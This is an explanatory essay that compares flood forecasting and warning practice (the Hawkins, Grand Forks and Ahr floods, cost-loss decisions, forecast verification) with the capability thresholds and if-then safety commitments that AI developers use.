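# Forecasts and Warnings: What Flood Practice Suggests for AI Capability Thresholds

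## What are flood forecasts, flood warnings and AI capability triggers?

Flood forecasting means estimating how high a river will be, or how much water it will carry, at particular places over the coming hours and days. It produces a curve for each place showing level or flow over time. Flood warning means using those curves to decide whether to alert people and, later, whether to withdraw the alert. Hydrologists treat forecasting and warning as separate jobs, and in both the United States and England different staff do them.

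Companies that build advanced AI models face a similar problem. Several have promised to have safeguards ready by the time a model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Keeping that promise means testing models, predicting how their abilities will develop, judging whether one has reached the dangerous level, and then acting. Companies usually combine all of this into a single published verdict on whether the model has crossed the threshold, while flood services keep the steps separate. Whether AI developers should do the same, and publish forecasts of when a model will cross a threshold, depends on how similar the two cases are.

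The International Commission for the Protection of the Rhine's *Flood forecasting and announcement* describes what a forecaster supplies as "probable water levels and their development in time". The World Meteorological Organization's *Manual on Flood Forecasting and Warning* (2011), a guide for national flood services, distinguishes warnings from forecasts partly by timing and partly by purpose. Warnings go out when a flood is under way or imminent, and they are meant to get crews ready, tell people where and when the water will come, and give them time to protect themselves or leave. Purpose is a better test than timing, as an ordinary winter flood in Texas shows.

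### One flood, from gauge to warning

On the evening of Wednesday, January 6, 2021, the Sabine River near Hawkins, in east Texas, stood at 19.1 feet. Flood stage there, the level at which low ground starts to flood, is 23.0 feet. At 8:19 p.m. the National Weather Service office in Shreveport, Louisiana, issued a flood warning. It forecast that the river would pass flood stage late on Friday evening, crest at 23.7 feet on Saturday evening and fall back below flood stage early on Sunday afternoon. The office advised people to move livestock and equipment to higher ground.

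The bulletin's stock wording defined a flood warning as meaning that flooding is "imminent or occurring", but the flooding was still two days away, which is longer than "imminent" usually suggests. The bulletin was a warning because someone had looked at the curve and decided it was time to start moving cattle. If the office had waited for the gauge to read 23.0 feet, farmers would have had no lead time, which is the interval between a forecast or warning and the event.

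Forecasters produce the curve through a daily routine. The National Weather Service's *River Forecast Timeline* describes this routine for the West Gulf River Forecast Center, whose area includes the Sabine. River gauges report all day. At 6:30 a.m. forecasters combine radar and rain-gauge data into an hourly estimate of the rain that has already fallen. At 7:15 they adjust the national rainfall forecast for local conditions and enter it into the river model in six-hour blocks. The model calculates how much water soaks into the soil and how much runs off into creeks and rivers, and forecasters add what dam operators plan to hold back or release. They then change the output where their knowledge of the river gives them reason to. Between 8:00 and 9:00 they release the official forecast, a curve of river level against time called a hydrograph. Within five to fifteen minutes, a local office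 reviews it and issues a statement, an advisory or a warning. The cycle starts again at 1:00 p.m.

The forecast takes about two and a half hours, but the decision takes only a few minutes because people have agreed beforehand what each level at each gauge means. For instance, forecasters working on South Chickamauga Creek in Tennessee noted in a September 2009 bulletin that residents of one street have to evacuate when the creek reaches 27.0 feet. A river threshold is usually based on flooding that somebody has seen in a particular place, such as a street or a field.

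Even a quick decision to warn requires judgment. The person deciding has to consider how far to trust a forecast at that range, how long people need to respond, and how a needless warning would affect the way people receive the next one. The World Meteorological Organization says a household needs one to two hours to carry things upstairs or lay sandbags, while evacuating people along a large river can take days. A 2005 National Weather Service instruction tied the choice between an outlook, a watch and a warning to the forecaster's confidence, under the label "Ready, Set, Go".

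The Hawkins forecast was a single line with no range around it, and its crest was only 0.7 feet above flood stage. According to the National Weather Service's *Water Resources Services Program Management* (2020), river forecasters generally issue single-valued forecasts for the short term and probabilities for the long term. Many working flood forecasts therefore lack the statement of uncertainty that a forecast in the full sense includes.

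Between forecasting a flood and warning the public, a flood service also decides whether to raise its own alertness, a step most of the public never notices. Under the National Weather Service's *River Forecast Center Operations* (2021), a forecast center normally has staff on duty sixteen hours a day, and extends that to as many as twenty-four when moderate or worse flooding has begun or looks likely. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *ETL 1110-2-540*, a technical letter on flood planning, describes a similar escalation among local officials. They are first told of a possible threat, then go to key locations as observers, and only in later phases start emergency measures for the public.

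It makes sense to keep the internal step separate from the public one because a false alarm does much less harm inside the service. An unneeded night shift means some overtime pay, while a town that evacuates for nothing loses a day's work and perhaps some of its willingness to leave next time. A service can therefore alert its own staff on much weaker evidence than it would want before warning the public.

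### Who forecasts and who warns

In the United States, two kinds of National Weather Service office handle flood forecasts and warnings. Thirteen River Forecast Centers, each responsible for one or more major river basins, run the models and produce the forecasts. Local Weather Forecast Offices keep watch around the clock and issue warnings based on the centers' forecasts.

The National Weather Service's *Weather Forecast Office Water Resources Operations* (2019) makes the split stricter for some rivers than for others. For forecast points on large, complicated rivers, a local office that disagrees with the center's numbers may propose changes, but it must talk to the center first unless there is an emergency, such as a communications failure or a river changing too quickly to allow a phone call. If they still disagree, the official forecast uses the center's values. Staff must also enter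 any agreed change in the shared database, not just in the text of the warning, so that the bulletin and the public website show the same figure. These rules keep the people who decide whether to warn from quietly changing the forecast to suit their decision.

For small rivers the rule is looser, and local offices may produce or revise forecasts themselves whenever they think it appropriate. For flash floods the separation mostly disappears. The Weather Service began its flash flood program in 1970 for cases where the centers could not produce a river-level forecast in time to be useful. In these cases the center only estimates how much rain would make small streams flood, and the local office does the remaining work. In its slides *NWS Forecast Office "Battle Rhythm"*, the Dallas–Fort Worth office explains that the West Gulf center creates the river forecasts, while the local office issues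 them and produces every flash flood warning itself. The two also share a building. They divide the work as colleagues, with one firm rule about whose forecast stands on large rivers, but they are not independent of each other.

In England, by contrast, two organizations share the national forecast. The Flood Forecasting Centre (2026) describes itself as a partnership between the Environment Agency, the public body that manages flood risk in England, and the Met Office, the national weather service. The Environment Agency's *What happens at our Flood Forecasting Centre* (2016), a staff member's account, explains how the Centre's specialists pick up the first signs of bad weather from the Met Office's supercomputer, work out with the weather service's chief meteorologist what the rain will mean on the ground, and advise the Agency's forecasting teams. Together, the specialists and these teams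 produce a Flood Guidance Statement for emergency responders. The Agency then decides where to issue flood warnings.

At the Agency, according to the English flood-advice website The Flood Hub, Monitoring and Forecasting Duty Officers interpret the five-day national forecast for their own area, and different officers, called Flood Warning Duty Officers, decide when to issue alerts and warnings. A flood alert means that flooding is possible. According to The Flood Hub's *Flood Warnings* (2018), a flood warning means that flooding is expected and people should act immediately, and a severe flood warning means that lives are at significant risk. In the early hours of May 23, 2024, a severe warning for two places on the River Roe, south of Carlisle, came with the first flood message sent through the national Emergency Alerts system, which reaches every mobile phone in a chosen area.

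England also separates forecasting from warning only partially. According to the recruitment pack for the Environment Agency's *Deputy Director National Forecasting and Warning Service*, one manager is in charge of both. The Environment Agency's *Advances in flood forecasting* (2024) mentions technology to help issue warnings automatically. With that kind of automation, whoever writes the rule for issuing warnings makes the decision in advance.

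The World Meteorological Organization points out that in England the Environment Agency issues flood warnings but does not carry out the response, which falls mostly to local authorities and the emergency services.

Both countries record the forecast as a separate product before anyone knows how the flood turned out, although neither fully separates forecasters from decision-makers. In the United States, a performance branch at headquarters checks both river forecasts and flood warnings. When a town floods without notice, people can at least ask whether the forecast was wrong, or whether it was right and nobody acted on it.

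### If-then commitments

The AI counterpart of a marked river level is the trigger in an if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky described in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Under such a commitment, once a model can do a stated dangerous thing, the developer must have stated safeguards working, and it will delay releasing the model or developing it further until they are. Karnofsky had worked on the approach in 2023 with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and was then publicly arguing for what it called responsible scaling policies. Companies began publishing policies of this kind in late 2023, and by the time of the primer Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had one.

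AI capability triggers are appealing partly because people can agree to them while disagreeing about when a dangerous capability will arrive. Someone who thinks it is a year away expects real safeguards within the year, while someone who thinks it will never arrive expects to pay for some testing and little else.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns expert advice. Few people both know how to make a chemical or biological weapon and want to. A model able to stand in for an expert adviser, answering questions and diagnosing problems as they came up, could greatly enlarge that group. Karnofsky calls the trigger a tripwire. It is the ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give that person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He assumes the actor has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months,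 and no deep expertise. If a model has this ability, the developer may deploy it only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy nor store the model.

Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is harder than reading a flood gauge. In the ideal experiment, capable people without expertise would try to build the weapon, some with the model's help and some without, and researchers would compare how often each group succeeded. Nobody can safely run this experiment, and the nearest substitutes are laboratory studies with harmless stand-ins, which are slow and expensive. Most tests of what a model can do, which developers call capability evaluations, are simpler and often check whether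 the model can answer hard questions in biology or chemistry. These tasks are deliberately easier than building a weapon, so a model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but passing doesn't show that a model is close. The Carnegie Endowment therefore also describes a buffer, in which the developer agrees to act when tests suggest the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that a model has reached it.

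### Reading, forecast, verdict, decision

The Hawkins bulletin contained four different things, each on its own line, and any one of them can be wrong while the others are right. The observation was that the river stood at 19.1 feet. The forecast was that it would crest at 23.7 feet on Saturday. The threshold verdict was that this crest would be over flood stage and count as minor flooding. The decision was to issue a warning.

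A flood can also come without a warning even when all of these work correctly. In June 2007, according to the World Meteorological Organization, rivers around the English city of Hull had risen enough for alerts but not enough for a warning when intense local rain overwhelmed the city. The assessment of the rivers was correct, but the authorities had no warning system for heavy rain and overflowing sewers, which flooded Hull.

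AI developers need the same four things, and a capability evaluation supplies the first. It measures an existing model on a particular date, with whatever prompting and tools the testers gave it. The result can be too low, because better prompting or further training might bring out abilities the testers missed, or too high, because the model may have seen similar questions during training. Correcting these measurement errors would give a better estimate of what today's model can do, but would not on its own predict what next year's model will be able to do.

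The 10 percent in Karnofsky's tripwire is the chance that a person would succeed with the help of a given model. It is part of the definition of the threshold, just as 23.0 feet is part of the definition of flood stage at Hawkins. A forecast of crossing the threshold would be a different probability, such as the chance that some model from a given developer will have that ability by the end of next year. Even judging an existing model involves a little forecasting, because the model can gain abilities after release as people find better ways to train and equip it.

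A test combined with a buffer is fairly similar to a threshold-based flood alert, and less like a river model. The World Meteorological Organization describes these alerts as a basic service in which staff watch the gauges, extend the recent trend by eye or simple arithmetic, and raise the alarm when the level nears a mark. Its manual classes this as qualitative estimation, separate from quantitative forecasting. The method can work well on a slow river, but on a fast one the water may rise from below the alert level to above the flood level between two readings. A buffer on an AI threshold has the same weakness if one model is far more capable than the last.

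Actual forecasts also appear in AI safety planning, mostly as planning aids. The Carnegie Endowment primer gives the example of a company that expects models with the tripwire capability in a certain number of years and concludes that it must have its security ready by then. OpenAI's framework at the time went further by making a forecast one of the triggers. The company committed to hardening its security if it reached, or was "forecasted to reach", a high level of risk. The wording doesn't specify who makes that forecast, how likely reaching that level has to be, or whether anyone outside the company would see the forecast.

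Flood warnings and AI capability triggers differ in at least two ways. First, a river's forecast height and its flood stage are both measured in feet, so forecasters can compare them directly. A model's score on a biology test and a novice's chance of building a weapon are on different scales, so experts have to argue from one to the other. Most of the work in flood warning goes into the forecast, while much of an AI developer's work goes into judging whether the threshold has been reached. Second, a flood office warns other people, who then take their own precautions, such as moving cattle, whereas an AI developer measures and judges its own model and then has to restrain itself at its own expense.

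The pairings below are a hypothesis, and each could fail separately. The last column gives the condition on which each one rests.

| Flood practice | Possible AI counterpart | What has to be true for the match to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Gauge reading | Result of a capability evaluation | The test tracks the dangerous ability, and testers draw out the model's best performance |
| Forecast level curve | Estimate of when models will reach a capability | Capabilities grow in a way that people can predict with some skill |
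| Flood stage | Tripwire capability | Developers can say in advance what crossing it would look like |
| Lower alert level | Safety buffer | Capabilities don't jump the buffer between one test and the next |
| Finding that the river is, or will be, above flood stage | Developer's verdict on a threshold | Experts can connect test scores to real-world danger |
| Extra shifts at a forecast center | More frequent testing and early work on safeguards | Early steps are cheap enough to take on weak evidence |
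| Public warning | Decision to apply safeguards or delay a release | Developers will act on the trigger when acting is costly to them |

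## How does a forecast become a decision to warn?

The Hawkins forecast was a single line that peaked just above flood stage. A farmer reading it would have wanted to know how likely the river was to stay below that level, which a forecaster can answer with a probability. But the decision to move the cattle also depends on facts the forecaster doesn't have: how many animals there are, how long moving them takes and what else the farmer would be doing that day.

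### From many curves to one probability

To get a probability, forecasters run their models many times. The World Meteorological Organization's *Guidelines on Ensemble Prediction Systems and Forecasting* describes how weather services start each run of the weather model from slightly different conditions. They do this because nobody knows the present state of the atmosphere exactly, and small differences at the start can grow into very different amounts of rain. Hydrologists feed each rainfall forecast into a river model, which gives a set of river-level curves called an ensemble. If 12 of 50 curves rise above flood stage, a first estimate of the probability of flooding is 24 percent.

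That estimate can be too confident. When every run uses the same river model, an error in the model shifts all fifty curves together, and the spread between them doesn't reveal it. Forecasters therefore compare past ensembles with measurements from the rivers and use the differences to correct new ones, a step called post-processing.

"The probability of a flood" is also ambiguous. It can mean the chance that the river will be above the threshold at 6 p.m. on Thursday, or the chance that it will go above the threshold at some time this week. Suppose an ensemble has ten curves. Two are above the threshold on Tuesday only, three on Wednesday only and one on Thursday only. The other four never reach it. No more than three curves are above the threshold at any hour, so a chart of hourly probabilities peaks at 30 percent. But six of the ten cross it at some point, so the chance of a flood during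 the week is 60 percent. Because the crossings are spread over three days, someone who took the hourly peak for the week's risk would underestimate that risk by half.

The weekly figure comes from a simple identity:

P(river crosses during the week) = 1 − P(river stays below the threshold at every hour)

Hourly probabilities alone aren't enough to work out the right-hand side, because it also depends on how the hours are related. If the same three curves had been above the threshold from Tuesday to Thursday and the other seven had stayed below, the hourly chart would still peak at 30 percent, and the chance for the week would also be 30 percent. *On time-horizons based post-processing of flow forecasts* (2024) criticizes nearly all existing correction methods for treating each future time separately, which leaves out the link between one hour and the next. It proposes modeling all the hours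 jointly.

The ten curves also show when the river might flood. If we count each curve from the moment it first crosses the flood level, the probability that the river will have flooded is 20 percent by the end of Tuesday, 50 percent by the end of Wednesday and 60 percent by the end of Thursday, where it stays. This is a threshold-crossing forecast, and a published forecast about an AI capability would take the same form, with months or years in place of days. For a crew that needs a full day to put up barriers, the jump on Wednesday is the most useful part of the forecast. *The multi temporal/multi-model approach to predictive uncertainty assessment* (2017) develops a method for estimating both the chance that the river reaches a critical level within the forecast period and the most likely time for it to do so.

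### When is it worth acting?

Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L if a flood came. Someone who acts pays C whether or not the river rises. Someone who does nothing pays L if it floods and nothing if it doesn't, so when the probability of a flood is p, doing nothing costs p × L on average. Acting is the cheaper choice when C is less than p × L, which is the same as

p > C/L

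The fraction C/L is the cost-loss ratio, and it is the lowest probability at which acting pays.

Suppose a forecast gives two businesses on the same river a 30 percent chance of flooding. A shop can carry its stock upstairs for $1,000 and avoid losing $10,000 worth of goods, so its ratio of cost to loss is 0.1. A factory can avoid a $10,000 loss only by shutting down for the day at a cost of $5,000, so its ratio is 0.5. Doing nothing would cost each business $3,000 on average, which is more than the shop would spend on protection but less than the factory would, so the shop should move its stock and the factory should keep working.

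About thirty floods would follow a hundred such forecasts. The shop would spend $100,000 on moving stock upstairs and avoid $300,000 in losses, even though about seventy of the hundred moves would be unnecessary. The factory would spend $500,000 to avoid the same $300,000. A high proportion of false alarms can therefore mean that someone with cheap precautions is acting sensibly.

If the forecaster publishes only "flood" or "no flood", someone has to choose the probability at which the forecast switches, and that choice sets one cost-loss ratio for everybody. With a 50 percent cutoff, the forecast is "no flood", so the shopkeeper leaves the stock on the ground floor and is $2,000 worse off on average. A 10 percent cutoff changes the forecast to "flood", so the factory shuts down and is $2,000 worse off instead, and no other cutoff is right for both. A single-line forecast has a similar problem.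 If the line runs through the middle of the likely range, people who act only when it crosses the threshold are waiting for a flood probability of roughly 50 percent, whatever their own costs.

*Decision-making with probabilistic flood forecasts* (Dale and Wicks, 2013), a guide for Environment Agency staff, turned the rule into working procedures. In its example, an action costs £10,000, including costs to partner organizations and the public, and has saved an average of £50,000 in past floods, so it becomes worth taking when the chance of flooding reaches 20 percent. Each action at a site has its own threshold. Drawing up a staff rota three to six days ahead might need a 20 percent chance of flooding, while a cheap action against a very damaging flood might need 5 percent or less.

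Counting the curves that cross the threshold gives the same weight to one that barely crosses it as to one that goes far above it. For larger decisions, Dale and Wicks estimate the cost of the damage expected under each curve and take the average, so a couple of very high curves can justify acting even when most stay low. In their sample calculation for the Colne Barrier, a tidal barrier in eastern England, closing it costs £4,000 and avoids an average of £101,144 in damage. In closer cases they leave room for judgment to reverse the result. A run of recent false alarms might be a reason not to act, and a recent missed flood might be a reason to act. The duty officer records the reason for the decision.

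The rule assumes that the probabilities are calibrated, so that floods follow 30 percent forecasts about 30 percent of the time. If floods followed only 5 percent of those forecasts, the shop would be spending $1,000 to save an average of $500. The rule also assumes that L counts only the loss that acting would prevent. If the warning comes so late that the shop can save just a tenth of its stock, its ratio rises from 0.1 to 1, and moving the stock isn't worth it even when the flood is certain.

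The rule also assumes that people care only about their average cost over many occasions. A shop that a single flood would bankrupt has good reason to act at less than 10 percent, since it might not survive long enough for its costs to average out. The simple version of the rule covers only the choice between acting now and never acting, but people may be able to wait six hours for a better forecast. Waiting is worthwhile if it would still leave them enough time to act.

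The rule gives odd results when L is enormous. If a $1 million precaution would prevent a $10 billion disaster, acting is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 10,000. A count of fifty curves can't show any value between zero and 2 percent, and checking whether forecasts of 1 in 10,000 are right would take tens of thousands of them. The decision then rests mostly on a guess about L and on how the model behaves in conditions nobody has seen. Almost every alarm would also be false, so permanent protection such as a higher embankment starts to look better than a warning that people must obey repeatedly. Catastrophic AI capabilities raise the same difficulty, since very large losses justify acting on probabilities too small to check.

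### The case for probabilities, and the objections

In *The Case for Probabilistic Forecasting in Hydrology* (2001), Roman Krzysztofowicz, a hydrologist at the University of Virginia, made the best-known argument for replacing single-value river forecasts with probabilities. He observed that people had been arguing for probabilistic forecasts for almost a century, yet most working systems still issued single values and most research went into improving the best estimate.

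*The Case for Probabilistic Forecasting in Hydrology* gives four reasons to switch to probabilistic forecasts. Probabilities are scientifically more honest, because a single line hides the forecaster's doubts. They let a service base its warnings on risk, which combines the chance of a flood with the harm it would do. They also make rational decisions possible and bring extra economic benefits. These last two reasons follow from the cost-loss rule, since the shop and the factory can each act on a 30 percent forecast in their own way, but a yes-or-no forecast can't serve both well.

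The economic argument holds only if the probabilities are good. In his conference paper *Bayesian Theory of Probabilistic River Forecasting*, Krzysztofowicz argued that rational decisions require an estimate of the total uncertainty about a river's level, given everything the forecaster knows. His forecasting system estimates the uncertainty in the rain and in the river model separately, then combines them. According to *On time-horizons based post-processing of flow forecasts*, he required such a system to account for every source of uncertainty, to produce forecasts that match the river's historical pattern of levels over the long run, and never to leave people worse off, on average, than relying on that history alone.

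Few flood services met this standard or tried to. An interview study from 2010 found that only 3 of 24 European flood forecasting centers were fully running their own probabilistic river forecasts, although all had access to probabilistic weather forecasts. Krzysztofowicz's system is awkward to use with an ensemble because it has to combine many forecasts at once.

Users have objected as well. At the American Meteorological Society's 2013 meeting, Major General Michael Walsh of the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers told atmospheric scientists that having 61 models of a storm's track didn't help. "We need less data and more decision-level information," he said. In *Making Decisions Using Uncertain Forecasts*, Green, Kabir and colleagues (2017) worked on a problem the Environment Agency had brought to a mathematics workshop. They warned that more information doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions,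 particularly when parts of a forecast conflict.

A recommendation has to include somebody's costs, so a forecaster who gives everyone the same recommendation is again choosing one ratio for all of them. Walsh had a fair point about sixty-one storm tracks, but a probability of flooding at a named place is much simpler than an ensemble, and an organization that knows its own costs can turn that probability into an instruction for its staff.

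### Checking forecasts against floods

A single 30 percent forecast can never be proved wrong, since it allows for both a flood and no flood, so forecasters check many forecasts together. In May 2025 the World Meteorological Organization issued guidelines for doing this with river flows. Its summary of them, *Guidelines for Streamflow Forecast Verification* (2025), notes that Australia's Bureau of Meteorology tracks its forecasts at more than 500 locations and produces monthly reports on how they did.

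Yes-or-no forecasts are the easiest to check. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide from an international working group on the subject, uses an invented year of daily rain forecasts:

| | Rain fell | No rain fell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: rain | 82 hits | 38 false alarms | 120 |
| Forecast: no rain | 23 misses | 222 correct | 245 |
| Total | 105 | 260 | 365 |

The hit rate is the share of rainy days that the forecaster predicted, 82 out of 105, or 78 percent. The false alarm ratio is the share of rain forecasts that were wrong, 38 out of 120, or 32 percent. It is easy to improve either figure by making the other worse. A forecaster who predicted rain every day would have a perfect hit rate but a false alarm ratio of 71 percent, so neither figure means much without the other.

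Overall accuracy is a worse guide. Here it is 83 percent, but someone who knew nothing about the weather could have scored 71 percent by predicting no rain all year. Floods are much rarer than rain, so never predicting one would score close to 100 percent.

The basic check on probability forecasts is calibration, which the World Meteorological Organization calls reliability. Forecasters take all the occasions when they said 30 percent and check whether the event followed about 30 percent of the time, then do the same for the other values. Calibration alone isn't enough, because a forecaster who gave the long-run average every day would be perfectly calibrated but would never help anyone decide which day to move the stock.

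The Brier score also improves when a forecaster distinguishes dangerous days from safe ones. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30 percent chance of flooding on each of ten days, and floods occur on three of them. The three flood days contribute 0.49 each and the seven dry days 0.09 each, for an average of 0.21. A forecaster who gave 80 percent on the three flood days and 10 percent on the other seven would score 0.019.

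The Brier score can also make a poor forecast look good when events are rare. On a river that floods one day in a hundred, always forecasting a zero chance of flooding scores 0.01, where a perfect score is 0. Forecasters therefore compare a forecast's score with that of a simple reference forecast, such as the long-run average, over the same days.

A forecast can also score well without being useful, as JWGFVR illustrates with predictions of clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. The guide adds that overforecasting a rare event can be justified when a miss would have very serious consequences, as with fog at airports. That makes sense for yes-or-no forecasts, but a forecaster who gives probabilities doesn't need to exaggerate. They can honestly report a 10 percent chance of fog, and the airport can decide to act on any chance of 5 percent or higher.

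### Do people decide better with probabilities?

*Do probabilistic forecasts lead to better decisions?* (Ramos, van Andel and Pappenberger, 2013) tested this in a game with an audience at a 2012 geophysics conference. Each player had 30,000 tokens and controlled a gate that could divert a river away from a town. Opening the gate cost 2,000 tokens in compensation to farmers, and leaving it shut cost 7,000 if the river passed 3.9 meters. The cost-loss ratio was therefore about 0.29, which the players had to work out for themselves.

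The players made six decisions with a central forecast, an error range and a probability of flooding. They then faced the same six cases in a different order, this time without probabilities, and for four of the cases without an error range either. Those four cases show most clearly what the missing information did:

| Central forecast and error | Probability of flood | Opened the gate, with probabilities | Opened the gate, central forecast only |
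|---|---|---|---|
| 3.81 ± 0.07 m | 10% | 6% | 83% |
| 3.71 ± 0.16 m | 13% | 7% | 62% |
| 3.58 ± 0.37 m | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| 3.52 ± 0.51 m | 24% | 44% | 10% |

The central forecasts ranked these four cases in reverse order of their probability of flooding. The river that looked closest to flooding was the least likely to flood, because its forecast was so precise. None of the four probabilities reached 29 percent, so under the cost-loss rule the gate should have stayed shut each time. When players had the probabilities, most followed the rule in all six cases, keeping the gate shut in these four and opening it in the other two, where the chance of flooding was 48 and 53 percent. Without the probabilities, most players opened the gate in the two cases where flooding was least likely.

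Of the 98 players whose answers Ramos and colleagues analyzed, 72 finished the second game with less money than the first, 14 with more and 12 with the same. On average, they lost 3,000 more tokens in the second game. Some of that could have been luck, since only two floods occurred. But based on the stated probabilities, regardless of which floods occurred, the majority's choices would cost an average of about 8,600 tokens in the first game and 11,100 in the second.

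The experiment has weaknesses, as its designers acknowledged. Everyone played first with probabilities and then without them. The second game opened with a flood that caught most players unprepared, which may have made them nervous afterward. The experiment took only fifteen minutes, the players were mostly specialists, and nobody lost real money. The Flood Forecasting Service's *Uncertainty in flooding predictions* (2013) describes a similar game in which 80 hydrologists also made better decisions and had lower costs with probabilities. They too played the round without probabilities second.

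Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, psychologists at the University of Washington, ran a more careful experiment with non-specialists to find out whether false alarms make people ignore good advice. *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) reports the experiment, and LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), gives the full results.

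Students managed a road-salting company for sixty simulated nights. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting paid once the chance of frost reached 20 percent. All the students saw a temperature forecast, and most also received advice from a computer program. The program recommended salting once the chance of frost reached 10, 20, 30 or 40 percent, depending on the student's group. About half of the students who received advice also saw the probability of frost. A control group saw only the temperature forecast. The analysis covered 354 people.

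At the 10 percent setting, the program recommended salting on 56 of the 60 nights, and 68 percent of those recommendations were false alarms. At 40 percent, it recommended salting on 15 nights, and 53 percent of those were false alarms, but it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights.

LeClerc scored each decision by its expected cost so that luck would not affect the results. Perfect use of the 20 percent rule would have cost $920 a night. The control group averaged $1,084. Advice at the correct 20 percent setting lowered the average only to $1,050, but showing the probability with that advice lowered it to $991. Among people who saw only the advice, raising the setting from 20 to 30 percent to reduce false alarms made no statistically significant difference to their decisions, their trust in the forecasts or how often they followed the advice.

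Students trusted the forecasts more when there were fewer false alarms, and the 10 percent setting produced the worst decisions. But showing people the probability helped more than cutting false alarms did. The false alarm ratio varied only between 53 and 68 percent, and freezing nights were common, so the experiment is weak evidence about a town that has one real flood and several needless evacuations in twenty years.

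People can quickly stop following advice that comes without probabilities. In an earlier version of the game, the program used the correct setting, and nearly 60 percent of its recommendations to salt were false alarms. Students followed its advice for an average of three nights before giving up. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, a separate laboratory study that used a cost-loss game, found that firm recommendations worked better for persuading people to carry on as normal, while probabilities worked better for persuading them to take precautions. Giving people both provided most of the benefit of each. Explaining how the recommendation took account of risk was a poor substitute for showing the probability.

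People's opinion of a forecast depends on more than its quality. In *Willingness-to-pay for a probabilistic flood forecast* (Arnal, Ramos and colleagues, 2016), players bid for forecasts in another flood game. What they would pay depended partly on how good they thought their earlier forecasts had been, and they linked the quality of those forecasts to how well they thought they had played. A service could therefore lose support for a well-calibrated forecast after a few unlucky decisions.

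Low probabilities are the main exception to the good results. In LeClerc's earlier experiments, salting was the better choice whenever the chance of frost was above about 17 percent. But when the chance was between 17 and 23 percent, students who saw the probability salted less often than students who saw only a temperature, apparently because a one-in-five chance seemed reassuringly low. The program's advice clearly helped only in this range. Warnings about very damaging events often have to go out at probabilities this low or far lower, so a service that warns on small probabilities has good reason to publish a recommendation next to the number.

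## What has gone wrong between flood forecasts and warnings?

### Grand Forks, 1997

For weeks in the spring of 1997, the National Weather Service told Grand Forks, North Dakota, that the Red River would peak at 49 feet, according to MPR News' *Flood forecasting improves after 1997 disaster* (2007). It gave neither a probability nor a recommendation with that number. In April the river reached 54 feet. The flood forced 50,000 people out of their homes in Grand Forks and East Grand Forks, Minnesota, and part of the historic downtown burned while its streets were under water.

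The Weather Service was responsible for the forecast, and the town decided how high to build its dikes. Grand Forks built to 52 feet, according to Progress Pond, a blog that discusses a newspaper account of the disaster. That was three feet above the forecast, to allow for error. Whether that margin was generous or thin depends on how far forecasts of this kind usually miss.

Suppose forecast errors follow a bell curve centered on zero. The chance that the river tops the dike then depends on the curve's standard deviation, a measure of how large the errors tend to be:

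| Standard deviation of the forecast error | Chance that a river forecast to crest at 49 feet tops 52 feet |
|---|---|
| 1 foot | 0.1% |
| 3 feet | 16% |
| 5 feet | 27% |

These figures are invented, but forecasters can estimate the real spread from their past errors on the same river. A town needs that estimate because a forecast of 49 feet looks the same whether the spread is one foot or five. If the spread is one foot, the town can reasonably stop piling up sandbags at 52 feet. If it is five feet, a 52-foot dike leaves the town with more than a one-in-four chance of losing what lies behind it. Under the cost-loss rule, the town should then build higher if it can, and move people and valuables out if it can't.

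Some residents blamed the forecasters. In the newspaper article that the blog quotes, Ashley Shelby wrote that many people considered the episode "the biggest mistake in the modern history of the National Weather Service". In *Who decides?*, Pielke (1999) examined who had been responsible for what. *Oceanography in the 21st Century*, an online textbook, uses his analysis to show "how even good forecasts can lead to trouble".

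The height of a dike determines how much flood risk a town accepts, and that choice belongs to the people behind the dike. If a forecaster reduces the range of possible crests to one figure, and the town adds three feet and starts building, nobody has knowingly chosen the level of risk. Morss and Wahl (2007), in *An ethical analysis of hydrometeorological prediction*, examined the case with a method taken from medical and business ethics. One issue they raised was the trade-off between wanting a definite forecast and risking a missed flood. The medical parallel fits well, because a surgeon who tells a patient only that the operation will succeed has more or less given consent on the patient's behalf.

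The missing range explains only part of what went wrong. *Caveant admonitus (“Let the forewarned beware”)*, a review of the flood, found breakdowns at every stage from collecting data to carrying out decisions, and in the communication between stages. Poor handling of forecast uncertainty was only one of its findings. It is also unclear whether the town could have raised its dikes much higher in the time it had, whatever probabilities it had been given.

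Still, people in practice treated a forecast of 49 feet as assurance that 52 feet was safe. Similarly, if a company announces only that its AI model is below a danger threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model is far below the threshold or just short of it. Forecasters on the Red River now give a range of possible crests. The *Grand Forks Herald*, as cited in Reuters Events' *The good Lord willing and the creek dont rise*, called this a marked improvement on 1997.

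### The Ahr valley, 2021

On July 14 and 15, 2021, up to 150 millimeters of rain fell over a wide area of western Germany and its neighbors within 15 to 18 hours. Three weeks of repeated rain had already nearly saturated the soil in the worst-hit places, and the hills channeled the runoff into narrow valleys. In the valley of the Ahr, a tributary of the Rhine, 135 people died and at least 766 were injured, according to Aussiedlerbote's *Thousands of pages on disaster*.

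From July 9, five days before the flood, forecasts showed a high probability of flooding in the affected regions, according to *Post event response in the aftermath of the flash floods across Europe*, an account by the flood-modeling company Fathom. But a district official deciding whether to evacuate a particular village needs to know what one river will do, and can't determine that from a probability for a whole region.

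The European flood forecasting system was supposed to help predict how rainfall would affect rivers. An expert in the Helmholtz Climate Initiative's *One year after the flood* called its rainfall forecasts excellent, but asked whether it had turned them into adequate flood warnings. The system's role was especially unclear for river basins smaller than 2,000 square kilometers, such as the Ahr's. Each German state also ran its own river model, and a year after the flood the expert was still asking how good the states' warnings had been and whether they had agreed.

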